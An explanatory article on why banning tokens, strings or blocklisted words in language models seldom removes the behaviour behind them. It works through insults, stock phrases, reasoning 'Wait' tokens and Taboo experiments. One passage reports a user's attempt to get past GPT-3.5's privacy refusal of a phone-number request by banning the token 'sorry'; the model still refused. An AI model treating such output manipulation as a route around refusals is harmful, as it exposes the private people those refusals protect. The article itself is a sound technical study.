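# Why banning a single token from a language model does not remove the behaviour it stands for

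## Tokens, word lists and the claim to be tested

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. The people who build or run one sometimes want it never to write a certain word, such as an insult. They can block the word while the model is writing, remove documents that contain it from the training data, or replace it with another word before training starts. These methods make the word rare or eliminate it, but the behaviour it stands for, here a tendency to insult people, usually survives. Understanding why it survives, and when it doesn't, requires some knowledge of how models handle text.

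### From text to tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which come from a vocabulary that the designers fix before training. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, a single character or a byte (the small unit in which computers store text). Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes as the most common method. In this method, a program starts with single characters or bytes as its only tokens. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the designers chose.

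*Large Language Models* (2026) uses the text "abcababc" as a toy example. The pair "ab" occurs three times, more than any other, so it becomes a token and the text shrinks from eight tokens to five: ab, c, ab, ab, c. In the next round, "ab" followed by "c" is the most common pair, so "abc" also becomes a token, which leaves abc, ab, abc. To split a new text, the program first breaks it into single characters. It then joins neighbours as long as the joined piece is in the vocabulary, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

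On real text, common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several pieces, but the small pieces stay in the vocabulary. Byte-level versions of the method start from the 256 possible byte values, so they can encode any string. Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). They also contain near-duplicates. For example, "time" and "time" with a space in front of it are separate tokens with different numbers, according to an OpenAI help page.

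### How a model chooses the next token

Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

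Suppose the text so far is "Don't be such a" and only three tokens are in play: "fool" with a logit of 2, "clown" with 1 and "baby" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A token ban sets one logit so low that the program cannot choose that token, whatever the context. Setting the logit of "fool" to minus infinity reduces its probability to zero and raises "clown" to 0.73 and "baby" to 0.27, leaving their ratio unchanged. In general, a ban on token $i$ multiplies every other probability by $1/(1-p_i)$, so the other tokens receive the banned token's probability in proportion to their own.

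OpenAI lets programmers add a number between −100 and 100 to any token's logit, and −100 blocks the token in most cases. In one of the company's examples, a recipe generator should not mention pots. After the ban on "pot", the recipe might say "saucepan" instead, which OpenAI's help page describes as a success. That may be true for a cook without a pot, but someone who banned an insult and got its nearest synonym would not call it a success, though the mechanism is the same.

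The model learns to produce its logits by predicting the next token at each position in an enormous amount of text. This is maximum-likelihood training, and the error at each position is $-\log p_w$, where $w$ is the token that actually followed. The slope of this error with respect to a logit is $p_w - 1$ for the token that followed and $p_i$ for any other token $i$. Each correction therefore raises the logit of the token that followed and lowers the others in proportion to the probability they had.

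The model uses the same internal numbers, its parameters, in every context, so a correction on one sentence also shifts the scores in similar sentences. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) recall an older technique, word vectors, which places words that occur together near each other in a space of numbers, ideally so that similar words get similar vectors. They write that training a whole model on text ideally develops general-purpose knowledge, from the spelling and meaning of words to the fact that a tuba won't fit in most backpacks. Nobody enters a definition of "fool"; the model learns the word through many adjustments made on sentences containing "fool", "clown" and related words.

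### Three places to ban a word

The first place to apply a ban is the output. Many words span several tokens, and banning every piece would also block harmless words that share those pieces. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) therefore encoded each forbidden word as a sequence of tokens and blocked only the token that would complete the sequence. This blocks the word only when it is divided into tokens in that particular way. A string ban is stricter because it blocks the characters however the tokens divide them. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

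Document filtering happens before training, when the builders drop every document that contains a forbidden word. The third option also changes the training text, but it keeps the documents and replaces the forbidden words with something milder or a blank.

All three need a blocklist. One widely used example is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-image company made to keep rude terms out of its search suggestions and recommendations. It covers 27 languages, including Klingon. Its compilers chose entries by asking what they wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, and they admit that the answer is subjective and a best guess. Some entries are odd out of context, such as "tied up" and "make me some", which Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) mention in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*.

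In 2019 Raffel and colleagues at Google used the list, which was meant for picture searches, to build the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). C4 is about 750 gigabytes of English text from the web. They removed every page that contained even one word on the list, whatever the page was about. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus and counted 365 million documents with this step and 395 million without it. Google used C4 to train T5. DeepMind also used it in training Gopher and Chinchilla, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024).

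### Five levels

When someone says they have "banned idiot", it is often unclear what they have banned. At least five things could be meant.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One entry in the model's vocabulary | "idiot" with a space in front |
| Spelling | A run of characters, however the tokens divide it | i-d-i-o-t, as one token or several |
| Word | A dictionary word in all its forms | "idiot", "Idiots", a typo |
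| Meaning | An idea, in whatever words | "fool", "not very bright" |
| Behaviour | A tendency to produce outputs with a certain meaning or effect | Belittling people, by name-calling or by mock praise |

Each item in the table corresponds to many items at the level above it, so banning one leaves the others available. A ban can also remove harmless text, because one word can have several meanings. Arnett and colleagues repeatedly found a common insult from the bad-words list in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always referred to female dogs or other animals. Banning the word would have removed notices about dogs from the collection without removing any insults.

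### The argument in premises

The case against word bans runs as follows.

1. A ban acts on a token or a string.
2. Many other strings carry the same meaning.
3. The model gives those other strings a real share of the probability.
4. What makes the model produce them was learned from contexts, and not from the banned word alone.

So the ban leaves the behaviour in place.

The first three premises are nearly enough for a ban at output, because the model's parameters don't change. The fourth explains why the alternatives exist, and the argument depends mostly on it when the ban is applied to the training data. Any of the four premises can fail to hold.

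The first is close to a definition for output bans, but it fits document filtering badly, because document filtering uses the string only to select a page and then removes the whole page, including every other rude sentence on it. It also doesn't fit token-level filtering, in which a classifier reads each token of the training data in context and picks out the ones to remove or ignore. This method can respond to meaning to the extent that the classifier does.

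Premise 2 is true of most insults. Dodge and colleagues observe that text can be hateful without containing any "bad" word, for instance through innuendo. But sometimes the string itself is the problem, as with a password, a person's name, or a slur that offends even in quotation. And sometimes no other string would work. If a program accepts only "yes" or "no" as an answer, a ban on "yes" prevents the model from giving an affirmative answer.

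The third premise is a matter of degree. Let $p$ be the probability of the banned token at some step, and $q$ the combined probability of the other tokens that would deliver the same insult. The chance of the insult at this step is $p+q$ before the ban and $q/(1-p)$ after it. With $p=0.30$ and $q=0.20$, it falls from 0.50 to 0.29. With $p=0.30$ and $q=0.02$, it falls from 0.32 to about 0.03, so for practical purposes the ban has worked. At a single step, a ban can never raise the chance of the insult. (This calculation leaves out harmless-looking tokens that begin a phrase that becomes insulting a few words later.) The argument therefore supports the claim that the behaviour remains, but not the stronger claim that it is as frequent as before.

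Premise 4 seems the most open to doubt. If nearly all the text from which a model could learn to insult people contained listed words, dropping those documents would prevent it from learning the behaviour as well as the words. Whether training data are like that is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between insults and, say, technical knowledge that has its own jargon.

### How the experiments measure toxicity

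Much of the evidence on insults rests on one test and one scoring tool. The tool is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would probably drive people out of a conversation. It also scores insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. The 2020 version was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Jigsaw later replaced it with a model that reads bytes because, as *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) explains, fixed vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings and disguised words. These problems correspond to the first two levels of the table.

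Gehman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI created the test, RealToxicityPrompts. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages linked on the forum site Reddit and scored them with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare, so the researchers sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half, kept the first half as a prompt and scored each half. About 22,000 prompts counted as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation.

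This gives two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. Both are strict because they depend on the worst of the 25 continuations. If a model wrote something toxic in one continuation out of five, independently each time, its toxicity probability would be $1-0.8^{25}$, or more than 99%. At one in ten, it would still be 93%. A ban that prevented half of all toxic outputs could therefore look nearly useless by this measure, which matters when interpreting the small improvement that Gehman and colleagues measured when they banned the listed words.

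Perspective's own weakness, however, may make a word ban look more effective than it is. Gehman and colleagues warn that such detectors rely on swearwords and other surface cues and can miss subtler hostility. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, likewise reports that it systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. A word ban removes the cues to which the classifier responds best, so some of the improvement may come from insults it no longer detects. It agreed tolerably well with human judgement. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, its verdicts agreed with those of three of the researchers 80% of the time.

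The scores have also changed over time. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same prompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number of toxic ones had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676 because Jigsaw had retrained the model. Methods scored at the same time can still be compared, but comparing a 2020 figure with a 2023 one requires rescoring the older texts. This will be impossible after 31 December 2026, the last day of the service according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

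## A token is not a word

Someone who bans "idiot" wants to block a word, but a token ban blocks only one numbered entry in a model's vocabulary. The model can still produce the word from other entries, and the ban may also keep it from using the blocked entry in other words.

### One word, several entries

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a programmer wanted to keep GPT-3.5 from writing "assume" and found that the ban didn't seem to work. The token numbers came from an older model's vocabulary, so the program was blocking different tokens. Another user listed the right ones. The word "assume" is token 9855 with a space in front, 46151 without the space, and 63297 with a space and a capital. A capitalised "Assume" without a space is two tokens, 5733 and 3972. Blocking all four forms takes three bans and some way to handle the two-token form,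 and "assumed" and "assuming" have to be blocked as well.

A ban can work if it covers the likely forms of a word. OpenAI blocked both tokens for "time" and gave GPT-3.5 the words "Once upon a". The model continued with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from the first line of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

English words have few forms, but a Czech noun changes its ending with its role in the sentence. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, had a program translate English news into Czech. They then forbade the words in its output that did not appear in a reference translation, and had it translate the same sentences again. The program had been trained to avoid any words listed after the source sentence; its tokens were not blocked. Only 9% of the forbidden forms came back, but the figure was 34% when the researchers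 also counted other forms of the same words. They then trained the program on word stems, which should have covered all the endings at once, but the second figure rose to 39% and the translations got worse.

### Sixteen ways to write five letters

Banning the tokens for every form of a word still doesn't block the word, because byte-pair encoding keeps smaller pieces in the vocabulary. A model that cannot use the token "idiot" can still build the word from shorter tokens, down to the five single letters. Each way of dividing a text into tokens is called a segmentation. The tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, always produces the same segmentation for a given text, known as the standard or canonical segmentation.

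A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps between letters, and at each gap a segmentation either cuts or doesn't. If every possible piece is in the vocabulary, the word has $2^{n-1}$ segmentations, which is 16 for "idiot" and 512 for a ten-letter word.

Real vocabularies contain only some of the pieces, so the true number is lower. It is possible to count it from left to right. Let $N(j)$ be the number of ways to write the first $j$ letters, with $N(0)=1$. The last token in each of these ways covers letters $i+1$ to $j$ for some $i$, so

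$$N(j) = \sum_{i} N(i),$$

where the sum runs over every $i<j$ for which those letters form a token. Suppose a vocabulary contains the single letters, "id", "io", "ot", "idi" and the whole word "idiot". Then $N(1)$ to $N(5)$ are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. A ban on the whole-word token removes one of the nine segmentations. Removing all of them would require blocking at least one single letter too, which would affect every other word that the model spells out with it.

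### Whether models can read them

The other segmentations matter little unless models can understand them, and they might not, since a model normally sees only standard segmentations in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Broken Tokens?*, using 20 benchmarks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three were instruction-tuned, meaning that they had extra training in answering requests. The researchers kept the wording of the questions but split it into smaller pieces than usual, either at random or into single characters, and compared the scores with those for the standard segmentation.

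| Model | Performance kept, random pieces | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

So the best of the three lost less than a tenth of its performance even when it had to read letter by letter. When Zheng and colleagues asked the Llama model to repeat an oddly divided word, it got 92% right. But when they asked it to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one oddly divided and the other with a real spelling mistake, it was right only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model recognises the word but apparently treats the odd division as a typo.

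English may be a favourable case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar experiment covering 27 languages and six tasks. Under random segmentation, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. The same Llama model lost about 12% in the English experiment, though the tasks differed. Performance tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces, and English was among the most stable. Larger models lost somewhat less. On one question-answering test, the loss was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

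Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main comparison because Qwen's standard segmentation already splits them into pieces close to single characters. Such languages often have no single token for the word to be banned, so a token ban can only block letters and fragments.

### Whether models write them

These experiments show that models can read unusual segmentations, but a ban affects what a model writes. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* points out that softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every segmentation has some chance of appearing, though usually a small one. The experiments in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) indicate that the standard segmentation accounts for nearly all of a text's probability. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested answered in standard tokens even when the questions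 were segmented unusually.

How often models use a non-standard segmentation without any ban depends heavily on the task and the language. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) had a Llama and a Qwen model process short texts from Wikipedia and counted the outputs that contained at least one non-standard segmentation. The shares were 0.2% and 0.7% for rephrasing in English, 5.5% and 8.6% for correcting English spelling, and 27.6% and 44.4% for translating into Turkish. These are shares of whole outputs, so the rate for any single word is much lower.

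Banning a word's token makes respellings of the word more likely, by the same rule that applies to synonyms. If the whole-word token had probability $p$ and the pieces that would spell the word had a combined probability of $s$, the ban raises $s$ to $s/(1-p)$. With $s=0.001$, the new probability is about 0.0014 when $p=0.30$, which is negligible, but 0.10 when $p=0.99$. The higher $p$ was, the more the ban raises the probability of a respelling. An insult usually competes with several other words, so its $p is seldom as high as 0.99, but $p$ can be that high for the answer to a question with only one right answer.

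*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* gives an example from the makers of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose players could ban words from their stories. They asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the capital of France and lowered the logit of the token for "Paris" with a leading space. GPT-3 could still build a lower-case "paris" from the token "par", so they had to lower that too, after which it replied "France is a country". OpenAI's service accepted at most 300 such entries at a time, so if every word needs several, a user could ban far fewer than 300 words.

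One example doesn't show how often a token ban leads to a respelling, and there seems to be no direct count. The closest figures come from another experiment by Jon and colleagues. Their translation program developed several candidate translations in parallel, and a filter dropped any candidate that completed a forbidden sequence of tokens. At the strictest setting, 5% of the forbidden words still appeared when the researchers banned only doubtful words from a first translation, and 9% when they banned nearly all of its content words. Because the filter compared tokens, these words presumably got through when they were split into different tokens or capitalized differently. The test had only 50 sentences, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that respelling lets few banned words through.

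Once a model has respelled a word, though, it tends to keep doing so. In longer translations into German, Chatzi and colleagues found that after OpenAI's GPT-4o mini split a word into tokens in a non-standard way, it split all later occurrences the same way in 88% of cases. Models imitate the text they are continuing, which can produce misspellings. When Zheng and colleagues gave models without instruction tuning questions split into single characters, the models produced words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Instruction-tuned models avoided this, apparently because their training separates the question from the answer. That separation may not help much when the model itself respells a word, because the respelled word is in the answer.

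### Innocent words

The opposite error, blocking too much, is probably more damaging in practice. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which some vocabularies split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first piece also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. In the forum thread about "assume", the capitalised form shares its second piece with "presume", so blocking that piece would affect both words.

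Problems of this kind contributed to the end of AI Dungeon's word bans. According to AI Dungeon's *What happened to Banned Words?*, a player who banned "car" might still see "Car", while the ban could also make "cartoon", "carry" and "scar" less likely. Which words are affected depends on the model's vocabulary, because a common word such as "carry" often has its own token, which a ban on "car" would not affect. Few players knew how tokens work, and fewer still looked up every token they needed. The errors also add up quickly over a list of related words. In an experiment with the word game Taboo, a ban caught an average of 469 tokens per card by mistake.

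Gehman and colleagues avoided most of this damage by blocking only the token that would complete a forbidden word. If "catatonic" is forbidden, the model can still write "cat" but can't follow it with "atonic". By then, however, "cat" is already in the text, and the model has to continue it some other way. It would be better to return to the point before the word began.

### Going back and choosing again

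Paech and colleagues built a string ban that does this, called the Antislop Sampler. It targets what they call slop, rather than insults. Slop is the stock words and phrases that make a text recognisable as the work of a language model. The sampler lets the model write normally while recording each token and the probabilities at each position.

1. After each new token, the sampler searches the text for forbidden strings.
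2. If it finds one, it deletes everything back to the token with which the string began.
3. It multiplies that token's probability at that position by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It removes candidates that are far less probable than the best remaining one, so that the replacement makes sense, and draws again.
5. If the same token comes up again, it lets the string stand there, because it could otherwise go back forever.

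At $s=1$ the probability shrinks by a factor of ten billion, which is effectively a full ban. Lower values allow exceptions. In the researchers' example, "tapestry" is on the list, but a user has asked for an essay about tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s=0.2$, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. "Mural" is then about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry". The threshold is a tenth, so the sampler discards "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry".

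The sampler searches the written text, so it doesn't matter how the model divided a word into tokens. The search ignores capitals and matches only whole words, so a ban on "cat" doesn't affect "cation". A ban on "idiot" would also miss "idiots", so the plural needs its own entry or a pattern that covers both. The sampler also accepts patterns for whole sentence types, which the researchers used to remove all sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of one small model.

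In the main comparison, Paech and colleagues had Google's Gemma-3-12B write 1,000 stories per condition, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 forbidden patterns. GPT-5 graded the writing out of 100, checking for spelling, coherence and repetition. The unrestricted model scored 67.8. The sampler suppressed every listed pattern at all three list sizes, and its stories scored slightly higher than the unrestricted model's. Token bans lowered the score sharply, to 28 for the longest list. The stories became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent, and the researchers considered token bans unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

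This was a hard test for token bans. Half of the 2,000 patterns were phrases of two or three words, and a ban that acts on the first token of "voice barely whisper" has to block "voice". With eight thousand entries, it blocks the beginnings of much of ordinary English. A list of ten insults would do far less harm, so the result is better evidence of how token bans scale than of how small ones perform. No human panel has repeated the grading, and the researchers list suppressing toxic text as future work.

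The sampler's precision slows generation. With 1,000 patterns, output per second fell by 69%, so a text takes about 3 times as long. With 8,000, it fell by 96%, so a text takes about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case values, because few users would need such long lists and a better implementation could save some of the time. The sampler also requires access to the model's probabilities and the ability to restart the model at an earlier point, which not every commercial service allows. Some models don't support even the simpler token ban. AI Dungeon said it dropped the feature partly because newer models lacked support for logit adjustments.

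To avoid the slowdown, the researchers also trained the model on the sampler's corrections. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises those of "Nadia", "Freya" and other names that were already plausible by the model's scores. The corrections are then part of the model's parameters, so it runs at full speed. Training suppressed 92% of the patterns on the shortest list and 83% on the longest, with little change in quality. It suppressed only 66% on Llama-3.3-70B, which the training damaged more easily.

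### When the string is the harm

Where banning a token is too clumsy, banning a whole string can be enough for some purposes. Gemma-3-12B, for example, writes the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often in its stories as people do in general. Readers object to that particular name, so the problem is solved if the model calls the princess Freya instead. However, the model may then overuse something else, and Paech and colleagues provide for further rounds of analysis to catch patterns that become too frequent after the first ban.

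Punctuation is a still clearer case. Many people dislike the em dash in text from chatbots and only want a comma in its place, so the string is the whole problem. A string ban needs to cover only one character, while a token ban must also cover the many entries in large vocabularies that join the dash to the following word. Asking the model to leave the dash out used to work poorly. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 wrote 11.5 em dashes per 1,000 words without instructions and still wrote 3.9 when told to use neither special formatting nor em dashes. DeepSeek V3 went from 8.7 to 1.6, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 complied fully. After the release of GPT-5.1, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would now obey a standing request to avoid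 the dash. With recent models, a string ban may therefore no longer be necessary.

A string ban that covers the common spellings of a private person's name will keep the name out of the output, even if the model doesn't follow instructions. It may not prevent readers from identifying the person, because a job and a home town can be enough.

Many AI Dungeon players banned words to exclude a whole subject, such as witchcraft, or modern technology in a medieval story, and were frustrated when the subject came up anyway. AI Dungeon now recommends instructions that describe what a story should contain, since a model may keep bringing up something mentioned in its prompt. Even a perfect string ban would not have given these players what they wanted, because it would have blocked only the words and not the subject.

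The same applies to insults. Suppose a model writes "Don't be such an idiot" and the sampler finds the forbidden string. It goes back to the position after "an", lowers the probability of "idiot" and draws again. The sentence still begins "Don't be such an", so the sampler draws from the other words to which the model gave a high probability there, and these can include an insult that isn't on the list, such as "oaf".

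## Euphemism and paraphrase after a ban

If "idiot" is banned, the chance that the sampler picks "oaf" instead depends on the probabilities the model assigned to the possible next words before the ban. The rule for banning a single token extends easily to a list of words.

### Where the probability goes

Take one point in a sentence, and treat each word as a single token. Let $I$ be the set of words that would complete an insult there, and $B$ the banned words, all of which belong to $I$. The ban removes $P(B)$ and divides every remaining probability by $1-P(B)$. The insults that aren't on the list had a combined probability of $P(I)-P(B)$. After the ban, the chance of an insult is therefore

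$$\frac{P(I)-P(B)}{1-P(B)}.$$

Suppose a model has written "You are an" and gives the next word the probabilities in the second column below.

| Next word | No ban | "idiot" banned | "idiot" and "imbecile" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| imbecile | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| oaf | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| expert | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| other harmless words | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| **Chance of an insult** | **0.70** | **0.50** | **0.25** |

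Banning "idiot", which has a probability of 0.40, lowers the chance of an insult from 0.70 to 0.50. Other insults make up half of the remaining probability, so half of the 0.40 goes to them. The chance would fall to 0.30 only if the whole 0.40 went to harmless words. In general, the reduction is $P(B)$ multiplied by the harmless words' share of the remaining probability, $(1-P(I))/(1-P(B))$.

A ban works better when harmless words make up most of what remains, because the context favours them or because the list covers nearly all the likely insults. In the example, banning the first word lowers the chance of an insult by 0.20, the second by 0.25 and the third, "oaf", by the remaining 0.25. The gains don't shrink as the list grows, so a list that misses a few common insults can reduce insults much less than its length suggests.

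A ban is less effective when the preceding words already make an insult very likely. After "You are a complete and utter", insults might have a total probability of 0.98. Banning words with a combined probability of 0.40 would lower that only to about 0.97, because almost no harmless words fit. The ban may still have some value, since many people would rather be called an "oaf" than an "idiot", and this calculation treats the two as equally bad.

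The probability left after a ban also determines how much the ban disturbs the text. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this the feasible mass. In the example it is 0.60 after the first ban, so each remaining word becomes 1.67 times as likely. With a feasible mass of 0.01, each would become 100 times as likely, and the model would have to write something it would otherwise hardly ever write. At most points in an ordinary text, insults are so improbable that banning a short list of them changes almost nothing.

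### One step at a time

The formula describes a single step, and the result over a whole sentence can be quite different. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five digits, each 0 or 1. The rules allow 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If the model gives every string the same probability, 00000 should make up 1 in 17 of the allowed outputs. But a program that blocks forbidden digits as they arise produces 00000 half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and only zeros are allowed after that.

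Banning one insult can likewise lead a model to use another. Suppose a model continues "You are" with "an" or "mistaken", each half the time, and follows "an" with "idiot" in 80% of cases and "oaf" in 20%. Half of its replies are insults. Banning "idiot" doesn't change that share, because the model now always follows "an" with "oaf". If the program instead discarded every finished reply containing "idiot" and generated another, only one in six of the replies it kept would be an insult.

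Discarding every reply that contains a banned word can leave a higher share of insults than blocking the word during generation. Suppose half of a model's replies open with "an", followed by "idiot" four times in five and "expert" otherwise, and the other half open with "pathetic". If "idiot" is banned, discarding leaves insults in five of every six remaining replies, while blocking leaves them in one of every two because "an" is then always followed by "expert". Which method works better depends on whether the harmless alternatives follow the same opening word as the banned one, since blocking a word doesn't change the words before it.

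### Refusing without "sorry"

A user described a plain case of this in *[Reproducible] gpt-3.5-turbo logit_bias -100 not functioning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The user asked GPT-3.5 for a person's phone number. The model refused, replying that it was sorry, that as an AI language model it had no access to personal information, and that respecting people's privacy was important. To stop such responses, the user banned the token for "sorry" with a space in front.

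The ban removed the word, but the new reply began "I'm afraid I cannot provide you with a phone number" and gave privacy as the reason. The user concluded that the original problem remained, since the model still gave the same response in different words.

In the formula, $I$ is here the set of words that lead to a refusal. After "I'm" in a reply to such a request, nearly all the likely next words lead to a refusal, so banning one of them has little effect. The second reply was also shorter and left out the remark about being a language model, but that may be chance, since there was only one reply of each kind.

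GPT-3.5 found another way of refusing without being asked to, so the case helps show what a model tends to do by itself. A larger experiment looked at a different habit. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often interrupt it with "Wait" or "Hmm" to check a step or try another approach. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) banned these words to save time. They collected the words that most often marked such interruptions, including "but", "maybe" and "check", and blocked every token that contained one of them, apart from obvious false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh".

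The ban shortened the working of three large models by 13% to 31% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy changed by between −3 and +6 percentage points. The models could still check their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B without the ban went through essentially the same algebra five times, announcing new checks as it went. Under the ban it checked twice, once to discard a false solution and once to test the answer in the original equations.

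*From Emergence to Control* (2025) lists other phrases that models use to signal such checks, including "I might have made a mistake", which contains none of the words that Wang and colleagues banned. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a narrower ban that blocks "wait" only where the model gives it a low probability. Under that ban, too, other tokens could start the checks the model needed.

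So the habit survived, but the ban seems to have weakened it considerably, probably because at many of these points the main alternative to "Wait" was to continue the solution rather than announce a check in other words. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from the length of the working rather than a count of checks. The ban also harmed some smaller models, which had learned to reason from the written working of other models. Their accuracy fell by more than 12 percentage points on the hardest of the three sets, which suggests that they depended on those particular words to check properly.

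### Playing Taboo

The game of Taboo directly tests whether a player can convey a meaning without its usual words. The player describes a target word so that others can guess it, without using the forbidden words on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and had two models play, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Descriptions could be up to 30 words long.

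The researchers compared several ways of forbidding the words:

- **Prompt.** The instructions listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and anything with the same root.
- **Masking in advance.** Before the model began, a program banned every token that matched the beginning of a forbidden word or of a related form.
- **Masking word by word.** The program let the model write, compared each finished word with the list, and went back to choose again if it found a match, much like a string ban.
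- **Steering.** The program pushed the model's internal state away from features associated with the forbidden words. The model received no list. The researchers tried this only on Gemma.

A description complied if it contained no forbidden word, no related form and not the target word itself.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
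| Prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Masking word by word | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

With either kind of masking, Gemma wrote no forbidden words. Its few failures were descriptions that used the target word, as were almost all of gpt-oss-20b's failures when it ran without reasoning. gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 12.9% of its descriptions when nothing was forbidden and in 17.5% under either kind of masking. The target wasn't among the masked words, and the prompt didn't explicitly rule it out. Blocking the target's closest neighbours apparently led the model to use it more often.

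Candussio and colleagues then asked eight people to guess the targets from the models' descriptions. The guessers were right in 38.1% of cases when the model had written under masking, 31.0% under steering and 23.4% when it had only been instructed to avoid certain words. The researchers suggest that masking forces a model into less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while instructions make it overly cautious, so that it gives too little information. However, the samples were small. There were 24 correct guesses out of 63 for masking and 15 out of 64 for instructions, and a difference of that size could be due to chance.

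These rates are far below what people achieve. Under the same rules, human players guessed 95% of the targets from each other's spontaneous spoken descriptions and 85% from carefully written ones. The speakers could adjust their descriptions as they went, which the models couldn't, but the written result is a fair comparison. The words left after the ban are therefore usually enough to identify the target, and the models' lower scores mostly reflect limited skill. About 16% of the models' descriptions had little to do with the target. Gemma, for example, described semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

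The models also switched to other languages, which the rules hadn't anticipated. This happened in 6% of the masked descriptions and 45% of the steered ones, usually with a switch to English, French or Spanish. Under prompting, the models stayed in Italian. A list of banned words in one language leaves the same meanings available in every other language the model knows, although in this experiment the switch looks more like a side effect of the intervention than a useful paraphrase.

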